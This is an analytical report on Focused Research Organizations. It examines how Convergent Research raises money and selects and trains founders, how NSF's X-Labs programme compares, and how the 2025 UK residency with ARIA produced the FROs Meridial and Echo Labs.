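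Other cases count against the stronger version of the claim. Specht and Slavov published their roadmap with no prospect of FRO money. Rodriques argued for the whole model in his thesis, and de Moura had been developing Lean for eight years when Convergent contacted him. Marblestone and Gamick also say that Nobel laureates have approached Convergent about promising projects, although Convergent's existence already implies an offer of support.

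On their own, these scientists had worked out little beyond the technology. Lean's developers had software and users but no organization, and the Lean FRO was founded almost two years after their first contact with Convergent. So Convergent is probably right that few scientists will plan the staff, budget and milestones of a $30 million organization that nobody has offered to fund. But the underlying ideas can exist before anyone offers money. Convergent is well placed to test the effect of offering funding, because it accepts ideas all year and sometimes holds calls with funding attached, and could compare the number and quality of the proposals each produces.

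### Raising the money

Since Convergent does not pay for FROs itself, it offers donors three levels of gift.

| Size of gift | What the donor can pay for |
|---|---|
| $10 million or more | Anchoring a new FRO, either by choosing from a catalogue of ideas that Convergent has already reviewed or by promising to fund a future FRO in a chosen area |
| $1 million or more | A share of an FRO that already has an anchor funder, or full-time research by potential founders while they write their proposal |
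| $10,000 or more | Roadmapping and the search for ideas |

Donors who join an existing FRO can reduce their risk by making the gift depend on progress. An anchor funder takes a bigger risk, usually committing before the team has built anything. Marblestone told the Hertz Foundation that a fixed term makes this risk easier to accept, because paying for a five-year project is less of a commitment than endowing an institute. He also thinks private donors are best placed to try new types of organization, since they don't face congressional oversight or rigid government procedures.

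Convergent's total of almost $400 million came from more than 30 donors, an average of at most $13 million each. Gifts can be as small as $10,000, so a few large donors probably provided most of the money. Convergent doesn't name them in its general account of its funding. Known backers include Schmidt Futures and two government agencies, ARPA-E and ARIA. Individual FROs have announced others, such as Simons Foundation International.

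#### One FRO's money

Lean FRO's known funding arrived in instalments, and the largest came from Amazon three years after the launch. The two published amounts, $5 million each from Simons Foundation International and Alex Gerko, are below Convergent's $10 million level for anchor funding. Either another donor gave more at the start, or Convergent is flexible about that level.

By the time Gerko and Amazon donated, Lean had many users and AI developers were relying on it to check proofs, so the donors could see what they were funding. An FRO that spends its first two years building a laboratory instrument may have much less to show when it needs more money.

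Marblestone and Gamick found that raising money is especially hard in the middle of a project, when a fast-moving team can't easily wait for funds. Convergent now tries to raise as much of the budget as possible at the start, ideally from several donors with similar aims. It is also building relationships with donors who might support many of its FROs.

Founders still have to deal with funders themselves. Rodriques told the Federation of American Scientists that he wants founders to publish early and talk to funders even when they don't need money, because both bring useful criticism. He strongly disagrees with some founders' view that FRO funding frees them to focus only on research.

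#### Starting smaller

Marblestone and Gamick would like to start some projects with just enough money to tackle the first problems. The results would help show whether a full-sized FRO was practical. For the price of one $30 million FRO, donors could give 20 teams $1.5 million each and watch the founders work before choosing among them.

They would then need more money to continue with the best. Small starts could also put off good candidates, since a professor or senior engineer might leave a secure job for five years of funding but not for one. Small starts would also favour projects that can produce something quickly, which may not be the most important ones.

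### The funder check decides who gets trained

Convergent checks for a funder before incubation, so donors influence who learns to plan an FRO as well as which FROs exist. Suppose two equally able scientists send in equally good ideas, one on brain mapping and one on soil microbes. If only the brain mapping idea interests a donor, only that scientist gets months of help with milestones, budgets and expert reviews.

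This order makes sense because a full technical proposal takes a lot of work, most of which would be wasted without a likely donor. Convergent's limited staff can also give each team more help if they take on fewer. An interested donor can say early what evidence would persuade them, so the founders don't spend months answering the wrong objections. If Convergent is right that scientists need a credible offer, it would be odd to ask them for a long proposal without one.

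The main drawback is that funders help decide after seeing only a few pages about an idea, before the team has written its milestones or experts have examined the full plan. At that stage a fashionable subject or a famous name probably counts for more than it would later. Someone with an unfashionable idea gets no chance to show that they could run an organization, even though they might have been the best leader for a different project. Convergent can offer a new donor a catalogue of ideas it has already reviewed, but this order makes it less likely to have trained founders waiting for each one.

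Rodriques, who helped invent FROs, has criticized this way of raising money, describing the matching of goals, projects, teams and philanthropists as "somewhat ad hoc". He would prefer government agencies to hold open calls, with money clearly available at the end of a regular selection process. He thinks founders would write better proposals if they knew the timetable and the funding on offer. The government would still choose the subjects, but candidates in those subjects would not each need to find a willing donor.

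The argument about wasted effort is much stronger for the long proposal than for a workshop or a few weeks of coaching, which take little effort and could show that a candidate deserves more help. ARIA's money has let Convergent try something closer to this in Britain, where it trains selected teams before they pitch for full funding.

### Public money in the United States

In August 2025, Caleb Watney, a co-founder of IFP, published a proposal for the US government to fund 25 independent research organizations called X-Labs. Each would receive $10–50 million a year for seven years, or $250 million to $1.25 billion a year for all 25. An earlier version, rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, had a target of 20 labs by 2026. IFP proposed four kinds of award:

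| Award | Purpose |
|---|---|
| X01 | Institutes where excellent scientists can pursue open-ended basic research |
| X02 | Organizations that build a specific missing tool or dataset, much like FROs |
| X03 | Organizations that find and support new projects, with Convergent as one of the models |
| X04 | Planning grants of $1–3 million for teams that are not ready for a full award |

X03 and X04 matter most for the supply of leaders. An X04 grant would let a team develop its plan without finding a private donor first, and an X03 award could pay an organization like Convergent to look for founders and train them.

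#### From Tech Labs to X-Labs

NSF announced its own plan, Tech Labs, in December 2025. AIP's *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams* reported that NSF expected to choose about three topics, pay two to four teams per topic to prepare for nine months, and then give one or two of them $10–50 million a year for at least four years. By the time the programme opened in May 2026, NSF had renamed it X-Labs and raised the planned spending to as much as $1.5 billion over a decade, according to The Quantum Insider's *NSF Announces $1.5 Billion X-Labs Initiative to Pursue Generational Breakthrough Science Efforts* (2026).

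A team applies with a proposal of no more than eight pages. NSF invites the best applicants to give an oral presentation with a budget and milestones. In slides on its quantum technology topic, NSF (2026) then sets out three phases:

1. In Phase 0, a selected team receives up to $1.5 million and has nine months to organize itself and plan.
2. In Phase 1, the teams that NSF keeps receive $10–50 million a year for two to three years.
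3. In Phase 2, NSF can renew a successful team for another two to three years at the same rate.

A lab that completed all three phases would therefore receive roughly $40–300 million, so the $1.5 billion would pay for 5 to about 37 labs. Even the cheapest lab would cost about as much as a large FRO.

Phase 0 resembles Convergent's incubation, but NSF already has the money and pays teams for the planning. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* lists the documents teams must produce, which include a budget, Phase 1 milestones and plans for governance and intellectual property. NSF pays for each one as a milestone. Leaders can keep their existing jobs during Phase 0 and need to work full time only from Phase 1, so a professor could try out the role for nine months first.

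Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, told Ruiz (2026) in *A New Model for Science Funding* that he had long wondered whether funders could bet on teams instead of projects. He also wants Phase 0 teams to make some technical progress, enough to move observers "from disbelief to doubt". Watney told AIP that larger awards make it more important to bet on the right team. When NSF spreads $50 million over 100 grants, a few bad choices do little damage, but when the money goes to a single lab, everything depends on one choice.

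#### What X-Labs leaves out

Rodriques hoped NSF would support work far from any market, including open-source tools. NSF instead wants X-Labs to produce commercially viable technology that is ready for private investment. It also chooses topics where it thinks US competitiveness is at stake. The five topics so far are scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, the design of proteins and genomes, and energy-efficient computing. None obviously covers software for mathematics or models of ocean carbon removal, both of which Convergent's FROs work on.

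NSF also requires an X-Lab to have a clear technical mission. An organization like Convergent would have difficulty qualifying because it looks for projects in many fields and prepares other people to lead them. So NSF has adopted something like IFP's planning grants for some teams, but no obvious equivalent of IFP's X03 awards. Someone outside the government will have to find and prepare the candidates before they apply.

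Critics have broader objections. Pierre Azoulay of MIT doubts that government funding is the right way to expand independent labs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026). Others fear that X-Labs will take money from universities or escape public accountability. Daniel Correa, the federation's chief executive, replies that X-Labs accounts for only about 2% of NSF's research budget, and that the money comes from the directorate running it. Correa isn't a neutral judge, because his organization supported Marblestone and Rodriques when they developed the FRO idea.

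#### What NSF has awarded

As of December 3, 2026, NSF listed no X-Labs awardees on its programme page. It had expected to select teams in the first half of the year. Quantum teams submitted proposals in July, and NSF scheduled their presentations for late August and early September, with Phase 0 to begin in December. It plans to start deciding which quantum teams will continue in July 2027, and to begin Phase 1 that September. Applications for AI in physical systems and for protein and genome design are due in January and February 2027.

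Teams may enter Phase 0 without knowing how NSF will judge them. In July 2026, R&D World reported that NSF had not written the selection criteria for Phase 1, although it promised to give them to the teams later. NSF had also not said how many teams it would support. If it kept the numbers from the Tech Labs plan and applied them to all five topics, 10–20 teams would enter Phase 0 and 5–10 would go on to Phase 1. Around half the leaders would then finish nine months of paid preparation without a lab to run. Some might be good candidates for private funding, since donors could review a full plan and nine months of work before deciding.

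## Who is chosen to lead

Convergent and its donors often have to choose people before there is a finished plan to judge. Convergent's 2025 *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK* gives the fullest description of the people it wants.

### What Convergent asks for

Ideally, an applicant:

1. has identified a bottleneck whose removal would make major progress possible;
2. has at least the beginnings of a plan for a coordinated system that would remove it;
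3. wants to build and lead an organization to do the work;
4. brings unusual expertise, creativity and drive, even without formal business experience.

An ecologist frustrated that nobody can count insects cheaply over large areas would meet the first condition. To meet the second, the ecologist would need a rough idea of how traps, cameras, recognition software and a public database would work together. A committee awarding an ordinary grant might ask about both, but Convergent also asks whether the ecologist wants to spend five years hiring engineers and negotiating with suppliers, which a grant committee would rarely ask. Convergent excuses a lack of business experience, but not a lack of technical expertise.

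Convergent accepts individual founders but strongly encourages them to find a co-founder with complementary abilities. It says teams with both technical and operational expertise have been the most successful, and it set up an online platform where applicants could look for partners. In the insect project, the technical founder might decide whether the cameras were accurate enough, while the operational founder handled the budget, hiring and the camera supplier. Either job could be full-time, and Convergent expects both founders to be equally committed.

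In the interview with the Federation of American Scientists, Marblestone also advised founders not to assume too much about who will do what, because roles change as a team learns to work together. Rodriques warned against people with big egos, who are hard to manage and make it harder for a team to come together. He thought founders from universities should be especially careful about this.

Rodriques also said that execution nearly always matters more than the concept. Half of Convergent's conditions, however, concern the applicant's idea. A selection panel can't watch someone run an organization that doesn't exist yet, but it can read their plan, and realistic costs and a sensible order of work are some evidence that the applicant could carry it out. Convergent's British interviews covered leadership potential as well as technical merit.

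### Habits of the successful teams

In ARIA's *Innovator Circles, FROs, and a look into biological computation*, Marblestone said that Convergent's most successful teams had shared five capabilities: a bias to action, rigorous experimentation, milestone-driven execution, engagement with early adopters, and the ability to define credible "impact-exits".

A bias to action means moving ahead without waiting for the perfect solution. Forest Neurotech needed ultrasound for its brain interfaces, and the company Butterfly Network already had ultrasound on a chip. According to Marblestone and Gamick, Forest saved months of work by arranging access to it early.

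Cultivarium's test of its growth-prediction software is a good example of rigorous experimentation. McCarty's *Inside the Laboratory for Extraordinary Microbes* describes how the team trained the software on nearly 16,000 microbes but left out entire families, then grew microbes from those families to check the predictions. Testing only on close relatives of the training microbes would probably have made the software look better than it was. Its predictions were correct 92% of the time for oxygen tolerance and 73% of the time for the best temperature, but were less accurate for acidity.

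The Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) set itself milestones that outsiders could check. According to Northeastern Global News' *‘Game-changing’ Alzheimer’s research by Northeastern professor is major beneficiary of $50 million*, its director, Nikolai Slavov, said in 2023 that he expected to increase the scale of protein analysis tenfold in two years and up to a thousandfold in five. Researchers label the proteins from each cell with a chemical barcode so that they can analyse several cells together. The previous best method could handle three at once. By August 2025, PTI had nine barcodes and could load three batches into one machine a few minutes apart, for a total of 27 cells, which was close to the first target. These figures come from McCarty's *How to Scale Proteomics*, an article whose reporting Convergent supported.

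A team has to find and engage its first users while it is still building. [C]Worthy, for example, worked with CarbonPlan, an established climate data nonprofit, to package and distribute its models of ocean carbon removal. An impact-exit is a way for the work to continue after the FRO closes. E11 Bio's technology could become part of a larger brain-mapping project elsewhere, so its leaders need to know what such a project would require.

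Marblestone said that Convergent wanted to teach these habits through its British programme, so an applicant doesn't need to have all of them already. Most start-up founders would probably claim the same five habits, and Marblestone did not say whether the less successful teams lacked them, so it's hard to know which ones made a difference.

### Who has led the American FROs

Convergent and its FROs publish short biographies of their founders, such as Convergent Research's *Andrew Payne*, *Henry Lee*, *Sumner Norman* and *Roberto Abraham*. These biographies and news reports show reasonably clearly who first led eight of the ten American organizations. The career stages are approximate.

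| FRO | Founding leaders | Previous post and career stage | Did they invent the method? | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E11 Bio | Andrew Payne | Doctoral researcher at MIT; early career | He invented related methods | Probably his research group at MIT |
| Cultivarium | Henry Lee and Nili Ostrov | Directors at a Covid-testing laboratory; mid-career | Yes, for one microbe | Their research at Harvard |
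| PTI | Nikolai Slavov | Associate professor at Northeastern University; established | Yes, with his lab | His research, after an approach from Convergent |
| EvE Bio | William Busa, later Elaine Houskeeper | Consultant, and data science manager at start-ups; both experienced | Probably not | Unclear |
| Lean FRO | Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich | Industry researcher, and doctoral researcher; senior and early career | Yes | De Moura's software, after an approach from Convergent |
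| Forest Neurotech | Sumner Norman | Researcher at Caltech; probably early career | Yes, with colleagues | Research at Caltech |
| [C]Worthy | Matthew Long | Scientist at a US atmospheric research centre; established | He led work on a related ocean model | His own published proposal |
| Dragonfly | Roberto Abraham and Pieter van Dokkum | Professors at Toronto and Yale; senior | Yes, they started an earlier version of the telescope | Their own telescope |

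In seven of the eight FROs, the leaders had invented the central method or something close to it, so they easily meet the conditions about having a bottleneck, a plan and expertise. Convergent had launched most of these FROs before it wrote the British call, so the match doesn't show whether it follows its own rules. The call probably partly describes the founders it already had.

Convergent prefers a founding team to have both a technical and an operational founder, but only E11 Bio, EvE Bio and [C]Worthy clearly had both. PTI's three founders all came from the same university lab, and Dragonfly's two founders are both astronomers. Convergent seems to have become more convinced with experience that operational founders are needed.

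Convergent sometimes made the first move. McCarty reports that its founders had already identified protein analysis as a promising area by the time Marblestone approached Slavov in 2020. But Slavov's lab was already developing the methods and had published reviews of how to improve them. Marblestone offered him a new kind of organization for work he was already doing, and the same was true of Lean's developers. There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of Convergent finding a gap and then recruiting a chief executive who had been working on something else. EvE Bio might be one, but it's unclear from its founders' biographies who had the idea.

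### Inventors, professors and managers

#### The inventor as chief executive

Lee's route to Cultivarium started at Harvard, where as a postdoctoral researcher he studied *Vibrio natriegens*, a microbe that divides in less than ten minutes, about twice as fast as *E. coli*. He spent six and a half years developing the tools to grow and engineer it. He and Ostrov, a colleague who became his partner, wondered whether they could develop such tools for other microbes in weeks or even days.

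Before Cultivarium, Lee and Ostrov both worked at Pandemic Response Labs, a high-volume facility set up for New York City. Lee was its director of genomics. According to Convergent Research's *Nili Ostrov*, Ostrov was its director of molecular diagnostics. Lee had also advised or co-founded several start-ups. So although they came to Cultivarium as inventors, they had already seen research turned into a large, routine operation.

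Norman's background was closer to pure research. He built Forest Neurotech on his work at Caltech, where he had helped introduce brain interfaces that use ultrasound. One of his co-founders, Tyson Aflalo, had been executive director of a Caltech centre for brain-machine interfaces, according to The Org's *Tyson Aflalo*. Long, of [C]Worthy, had led the team behind MARBL, a model of ocean chemistry and biology. He made the case for his organization in *A Focused Research Organization to Quantify Ocean Carbon* (Long, 2023).

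An inventor who becomes chief executive knows which parts of the work are difficult and can judge whether a new employee is any good. Other scientists are also more likely to trust the results. But inventors may grow attached to their own methods. If a rival technique were better for the field, an inventor who had spent ten years on the original might be slower than others to admit it.

#### The professor who keeps a post

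Rodriques and Marblestone's original proposal limited university scientists to advising or consulting for an FRO. Convergent has since been more flexible. In June 2026, Northeastern University still listed Nikolai Slavov as both a distinguished professor and PTI's founding director. His co-founders, Harrison Specht and Aleksandra Petelski, came from his lab, so PTI began with two people who already knew the methods and could run the work when he was busy at the university.

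Abraham chaired Toronto's astronomy department from 2020 to 2025, then took a two-year sabbatical to run Dragonfly with van Dokkum, who remains a professor at Yale. A department chair has to deal with budgets, appointments and unhappy colleagues, so Abraham had more management experience than most scientists. In the Dunlap Institute's *Revealing a Hidden Universe*, van Dokkum said that their donor, Alex Gerko, had also helped them decide how to structure the organization and find partners for the project.

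The British call requires founders to work full time for the FRO once it has funding, but lets them arrange with their employers whether to keep an affiliation. A temporary job is much less risky for a professor who has a permanent one to return to. But the FRO may then have to compete with a university for its leader's attention, or find a new leader when a sabbatical ends.

#### The manager beside a scientist

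E11 Bio most closely matches the team Convergent now says it wants. Payne had recently finished his doctorate, and Jun Axup Penman, the co-founder who runs daily operations, had spent years working with new companies. According to E11 Bio's *Jun Axup Penman*, she was a partner at IndieBio, a programme for life science start-ups, where she funded and advised more than 160 companies. She had also founded two companies.

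Penman has a doctorate in chemical biology, and most of the other managers are scientists too. Long's co-founder Alicia Karspeck spent more than ten years at the same atmospheric research centre as he did. She then led research teams at start-ups that analysed climate and financial risk, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Alicia Karspeck*. At [C]Worthy she became director of both research and operations. Someone with her background can tell whether a scientist's request for another six months is reasonable, which a manager from outside science might find difficult.

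Some teams look for a manager later. Beck Brachman co-founded Imprint in 2023 and leads it, and in 2025 the organization was advertising for a manager in *Chief Operating Officer (COO)*. Waiting saves a senior salary while the organization is small, but the scientists may already have hired people and signed contracts that the new manager has to accept.

### Two difficult candidates

#### A great scientist who doesn't want to manage

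An outstanding scientist who doesn't want to run anything could in practice still join an FRO as chief scientist if someone else were willing to be chief executive, although Convergent's third condition seems to rule such a person out.

Leadership roles at EvE Bio may have changed in this way, although the evidence is thin. The Org, an online staff directory, lists William Busa as chief executive and Houskeeper, under her earlier name, Elaine McVey, as director of data science. Convergent now lists her as chief executive and him as chief scientist. Directory entries often go out of date, and neither person seems to have explained the change publicly. Still, the apparent change fits Marblestone's advice to keep roles open at the start.

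Convergent helps with human resources and suppliers, but a scientist who is reluctant to manage can't rely on it to decide whether to dismiss a struggling engineer or stop work on a failing instrument. If the scientist refuses to make such decisions and has no co-founder who will, Convergent would probably be right to turn the project down, however good the idea.

#### A good manager whom the field doesn't know

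A manager without a scientific reputation would find it harder to meet the conditions. They might understand the bottleneck, but they would need others to produce the technical plan, and scientists might hesitate to work for them.

Houskeeper is the closest example. She has a master's degree in statistics but no doctorate. She worked in biology labs and at the medical technology company Becton Dickinson, then built data science teams at several start-ups, according to Convergent Research's *Elaine McVey Houskeeper*. Her co-founders supplied the reputation and specialist knowledge. Busa had been the first chief scientist of Cellomics, which pioneered an automated way of screening drugs on cells. Goetz, who runs EvE's screening, spent 30 years at a large drug company, according to Convergent Research's *Aaron Goetz*. Tom Helton, the chief operating officer, has both a doctorate and an MBA.

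Drug companies have screened drugs against biological targets for years, so much of EvE's work is keeping a large process running and the data consistent. A data science manager is well suited to that. She might be less suited to a project that depended on inventing a new instrument, where the chief executive has to decide whether two years of bad results mean the idea is wrong or the team needs more time.

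So a manager can probably lead an FRO if the method mostly exists and a co-founder has the trust of the field. But Houskeeper knew biology and had helped found the organization. Her case provides little evidence about whether Convergent could hand a finished plan to a capable manager from an unrelated industry.

### Will good scientists take the job?

When Convergent started, many people doubted that good scientists would want to lead or join an FRO. Marblestone and Gamick recall that critics expected academics to miss the freedom to choose their own questions. The critics also doubted that anyone would pass up tenure or start-up shares for a few years in an untried kind of organization.

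Marblestone and Gamick say that this has not been a problem. FRO founders and staff have led large projects at other institutes, helped to found corporate research labs, and held senior university posts, including head of department. They admit that even with competitive salaries, FROs struggle to match large technology companies for some highly paid jobs. Imprint offered an experimental director $159,000–$240,000 a year in Convergent Research's advertisement, *Imprint*. That is good pay for a scientist, but a leading AI researcher could earn far more elsewhere.

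The founders' careers support this answer only in part. Slavov, Abraham and van Dokkum are distinguished scientists, but all three kept their university positions, so their careers don't show that professors will give up tenure for an FRO. Payne had just finished his doctorate and had no permanent post to give up. Long is better evidence, since he left an established research career at a national centre.

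Losing academic freedom may also have been less of an obstacle for founders than critics expected, since most of them are continuing their own research with more money and more people. Lee had wanted to open up neglected microbes to research for years before he had an organization to do it. The scientists they hire probably give up more, because they have to spend several years on someone else's tool. PTI, at least, seems to have had little trouble finding them. It had 22 staff two years after its launch, and had planned for 40 to 50 scientists within five years.

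Founders don't necessarily give up the chance of equity for good, because an FRO's leaders can join the companies it spins off. Norman and Aflalo were among the co-founders of Merge Labs, which grew out of Forest Neurotech, according to WIRED's *Sam Altman’s New Brain Venture, Merge Labs, Will Spin Out*. This may make an FRO more attractive for projects with commercial potential, but it would do little for someone building free software with no obvious buyer.

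Marblestone and Gamick can describe only the people who came forward, not how many scientists considered leading an FRO and decided against it, or whether those scientists cared most about tenure, pay or freedom. Convergent needs only a dozen or so founding teams for a dozen FROs, so it could fill every post even if most good scientists would refuse. The proportion who refused would matter much more if governments wanted to create a hundred FROs.

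### The candidates nobody hears about

Convergent doesn't publish the names or backgrounds of the candidates it turns down, so it's hard to tell what it selects for. If nine in ten applicants were inventors, the seven inventor-led FROs would be about what chance would produce. If only half were, Convergent or its donors would seem to strongly prefer inventors.

It is equally unclear why candidates fail. A team might have a weak plan, a leader the interviewers don't trust, or no interested donor. Some people Convergent rejected may have gone on to run successful organizations elsewhere, which would be evidence that its criteria were too narrow.

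Convergent has good reasons not to name applicants, especially when an applicant's current employer doesn't know about the application. But it could still report, for each round, how many applicants had invented their method, how many had an operational co-founder, and how many in each group dropped out at each stage.

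## The UK founder residency

In 2025 Convergent ran a six-month, part-time programme in Britain for people who wanted to start an FRO. It chose five teams from nearly 100 applications and helped them write full proposals. ARIA then funded two of them. Convergent had prepared founders before, but case by case and mostly in private. The residency is the only time outsiders have been able to follow Convergent's selection process from an open call to a launch.

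### Starting with a funder

In Britain, Convergent had a funder before it had any candidates, the reverse of its usual order. ARIA paid for the residency and expected to fund one or two FROs at the end.

The arrangement came out of ARIA's search for "Activation Partners", outside organizations that help researchers turn their work into companies or other ventures. *One year of Activation Partners* (Shah, 2026) reports that almost 200 organizations applied after ARIA opened the search in May 2024. ARIA wanted new activities that were unlikely to happen without its support. On October 9, 2024, ARIA (2024) named nine partners, including Convergent, for a three-year programme. The copy of the announcement on Convergent Research's current website is dated October 9, 2025, but this is a year too late because the text refers to a spring 2025 call as upcoming.

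ARPA-style agencies call the teams they pay "performers". If no suitable team exists for a problem, a programme director can usually only encourage the nearest university group or company to apply. Convergent Research wrote in *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA* that the collaboration would in many ways be its first time helping a funding agency find gaps in its own fields and then "create a performer" to address them. Convergent hoped to launch at least one FRO.

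Having a funder in place limited who could apply. Each project had to fit one of ARIA's "opportunity spaces", broad research areas such as brain interfaces, programmable plants and mathematics for safe AI. It also had to be something ARIA's existing programmes would not produce, either because it was outside their scope or because it needed a new organization.

In return, applicants knew from the start who might fund them, roughly how much and when, but no team had a promise of funding. Rodriques has proposed giving applicants similar information in government calls.

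ARIA's programme directors, who run its research in each area, helped evaluate the teams. Mary Wang of Convergent told Shah that their involvement helped convince leading scientists that Britain was a good place to build an FRO. It also let ARIA spend months getting to know the founders before deciding whether to give them millions of pounds, whereas an ordinary donor might have only a finished proposal and a few meetings to go on.

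### From nearly 100 applications to five teams

Convergent introduced the programme in a webinar on January 31, 2025. According to Convergent Research, selection then had four stages:

1. Applicants could submit a concept paper, a very short form about the project. This was optional, but Convergent strongly recommended it because staff would comment on the idea before the full application.
2. They then wrote a five-page proposal covering the technical approach, the expected results, a plan of action and the reason the project needed an FRO.
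3. In April, a panel of experts held online pitches and interviews of about an hour with selected applicants, looking at both technical merit and leadership potential.
4. On May 15, the finalists spent a day in London with staff from Convergent and ARIA.

Convergent suggested a budget of £10–14 million over three to five years. Applicants could propose a more expensive project if they had a realistic plan for raising the rest.

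Convergent came closest to watching candidates work on the finalist day. Convergent Research's *Call for UK FRO Proposals* describes the schedule. In the morning, teams developed part of their concept in a workshop, and ARIA and Convergent questioned them about its long-term impact, ambition and main assumptions. In the afternoon, teams prepared a pitch while Convergent interviewed them about their make-up and strategy. Each team then had five minutes to present to a wider group that included other ARIA leaders.

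A day like this can reveal things that a written proposal can't. If an interviewer points out at 11 a.m. that a team has badly underestimated the cost of its instrument, the judges can see whether the founders have dealt with the problem by the 3:30 pitch. They can also see whether one founder answers every question. But the founders know they are being watched, and a day is too short to find out whether someone will still make sensible decisions after a year of failed experiments. Five-minute pitches probably also favour people who are already good at pitching.

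Marblestone and Gamick of Convergent say there were nearly 100 applications, while ARIA's Shah says more than 90 proposals arrived within weeks. About 5% of applications led to a place in the residency. ARIA funded two of the five teams, so roughly one application in 50 produced an FRO.

An acceptance rate of 5% isn't unusual for this kind of programme. Another ARIA partner, the investment firm Pillar VC, received over 600 applications for a fellowship that places AI researchers in British laboratories. Its first cohort had 18 fellows, about 3% of the number of applications. Rates like these depend on how easy it is to apply, and five pages is short for an application that could lead to £14 million.

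More importantly, about 95% of the applications were eliminated before the training began, based on a few pages, an hour's interview and, for the finalists, one day in person. The residency could improve a plan or expose a weak founder only among the five remaining teams. Neither Convergent nor ARIA seems to have published how many teams reached the interviews or the finalist day, so it's unclear which early stage eliminated the most applications.

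### Six months of preparation

The residency ran from mid-June to December 2025. It began with a week together in Britain, and most of the rest was online. Convergent asked founders for 20 hours a week, including four to five hours of sessions and 10 to 15 hours of work on their own proposals. A team had to take part for its FRO to be considered for funding, even if its founder was experienced.

Each participant could receive £20,000, which is about £38 an hour for 20 hours a week over 26 weeks. Convergent also paid travel expenses for up to two people per team. It designed the residency so that founders could keep their jobs if their employers agreed. This made it much safer to apply, because founders would still have their jobs if their team was rejected. But 20 hours on top of a full-time job is a working week of about 60 hours, which would be difficult for many parents or for anyone with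 an inflexible employer.

#### What the teams did

The founders' main task was to turn five pages into a plan for several years that worked out both the science and how to run the organization. They interviewed people who might use their results. Each team also organized a roadmapping workshop to survey its field and get ideas and criticism from other researchers. In the American process, a workshop can come before anyone has decided to start an FRO. In the UK, the founders already had projects in mind, which probably made the discussions more practical but also gave them a reason to defend their plans.

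Convergent hired a mentor for 10–20 hours a week. With five teams, this would have come to two to four hours per team. According to Convergent Research's *Mentor & Advisor, Science Entrepreneurship* (2025), Convergent wanted someone who had led a technology start-up, a science institute or a major research project, or who had funded and advised such work. The mentor was to meet each team every week, help with the workshops, arrange for scientific experts to review the proposals, and prepare the founders to pitch. Specialists in operations, law and finance also gave training, and the teams could choose a legal structure for their FRO during the residency.

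Marblestone told ARIA that training a group had allowed Convergent to develop better resources than it had when it helped founders individually. He also hoped that the founders would pick up skills from each other. Group training clearly suits subjects such as hiring or British charity law, where Convergent can answer the same question for five teams in one session. A founder designing a microscope may not learn much from one breeding heat-resistant algae, though they might still learn from each other's budgeting mistakes or from hearing how another team explains an unfamiliar technology.

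#### What the residency could not test

Convergent's published offer covered the founders' time, training and travel, but not experiments. The teams could show that their plans had survived criticism, but ARIA would have learned little from the residency about whether the technology worked.

The founders also had no staff to manage, so the residency, like a roadmapping workshop, showed little about how they would handle a growing team. That would be hard to fix in a part-time programme.

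The residency ended with a pitch day at the National Theatre in London in December. Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium* lists the five topics:

- brain connections and how they change
- ecological forecasting
- access to environmental data
- protecting corals from climate change
- hardware for trustworthy AI

Three of the five were about the environment, although ARIA's opportunity spaces also included robotics and programmable plants. The founders included university scientists, leaders of research institutes and people who had already started companies.

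### Meridial and Echo Labs

By mid-February 2026, ARIA had chosen the teams working on brain connections and ecological forecasting. They became Meridial and Echo Labs, Convergent's first FROs outside the United States.

#### Meridial

Meridial is building a microscope system to map the connections between nerve cells in living animals and follow them over time. Most existing maps at this level of detail come from tissue removed from the brain, so each map shows a single moment. To learn whether a drug changes these connections, researchers have to compare treated animals with untreated ones and assume their brains were similar before treatment. Meridial's system would let them compare the same connections in one animal before and after treatment. The team hopes this will lead to better drugs for brain and nervous system disorders.

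Its founder and chief executive, Mehmet Fisek, is a neurophysiologist, which means he studies how nervous systems work. According to Venture Café London, he has developed methods for recording from living crabs, fruit flies and mice. He therefore continued work in which he was already an expert, as most of the American founders did.

The project may have changed during the residency. In autumn 2025, ARIA described the team as building high-throughput platforms to understand brain connections in disease. By December the team's pitch was about "dynamic" mapping, and by the launch the plan centred on living animals. Perhaps expert criticism and interviews with users led the team to a more specific goal, as Convergent intended. But these descriptions are only one line each, so the plan may have been much the same throughout.

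#### Echo Labs

Echo Labs wants to make something like a weather forecast for ecosystems. Its founders, Kaja Wasik, Tosca Tindall and Molly Blank, argue that ecological data is slow and expensive to collect, that different datasets don't fit together, and that existing models don't capture how ecosystems change. Echo plans to combine large-scale measurements with machine learning in a continuously updated model that would estimate how resilient an ecosystem is and forecast its condition. A government could then act when a wetland was likely to decline, rather than after its species had disappeared.

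Wasik, the chief executive, has a less typical background for an FRO leader. She is a scientist who co-founded two genomics companies, Gencove and Variant Bio, and helped secure about $150 million in funding. She managed research partnerships at 25 sites around the world and later helped invest a £300 million technology fund. She had far more business experience than Convergent asked for, but her Venture Café London biography mentions no work in ecology.

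This makes Echo the clearest example so far of an FRO whose chief executive came from another field. Genomics is fairly close to Echo's work, since both involve collecting large amounts of biological data and finding patterns in it. Wasik also applied with a team and an idea, so Convergent did not recruit her to carry out a plan of its own. Still, her selection suggests that experience building organizations can make up for not having invented the central method.

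Yannick Wurm, the ARIA programme director who spoke for Echo at its launch, is a professor of evolutionary genomics. He has set up a real-time network for monitoring pollinators and has built start-ups. A funder with that background can judge a plan for measuring ecosystems better than most donors could. He may also be more inclined than most to think such a project is worth doing.

Meridial's aim is easier to check than Echo's. Other scientists will be able to see whether Meridial can find the same connection in a living brain a month later. Echo's "ecological intelligence" could mean many things, and people might disagree about whether a forecast of ecosystem condition was good enough. Both teams presumably gave ARIA detailed milestones, but the launch announcements don't include any.

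#### The size of the awards

Meridial received £14 million, the top of the range that Convergent had suggested to applicants. Echo received £7 million, 30% below the bottom of that range. In the launch announcement, Convergent Research (2026) called both awards "initial", and Shah described ARIA's contribution as anchor funding, so both teams may be expected to raise more.

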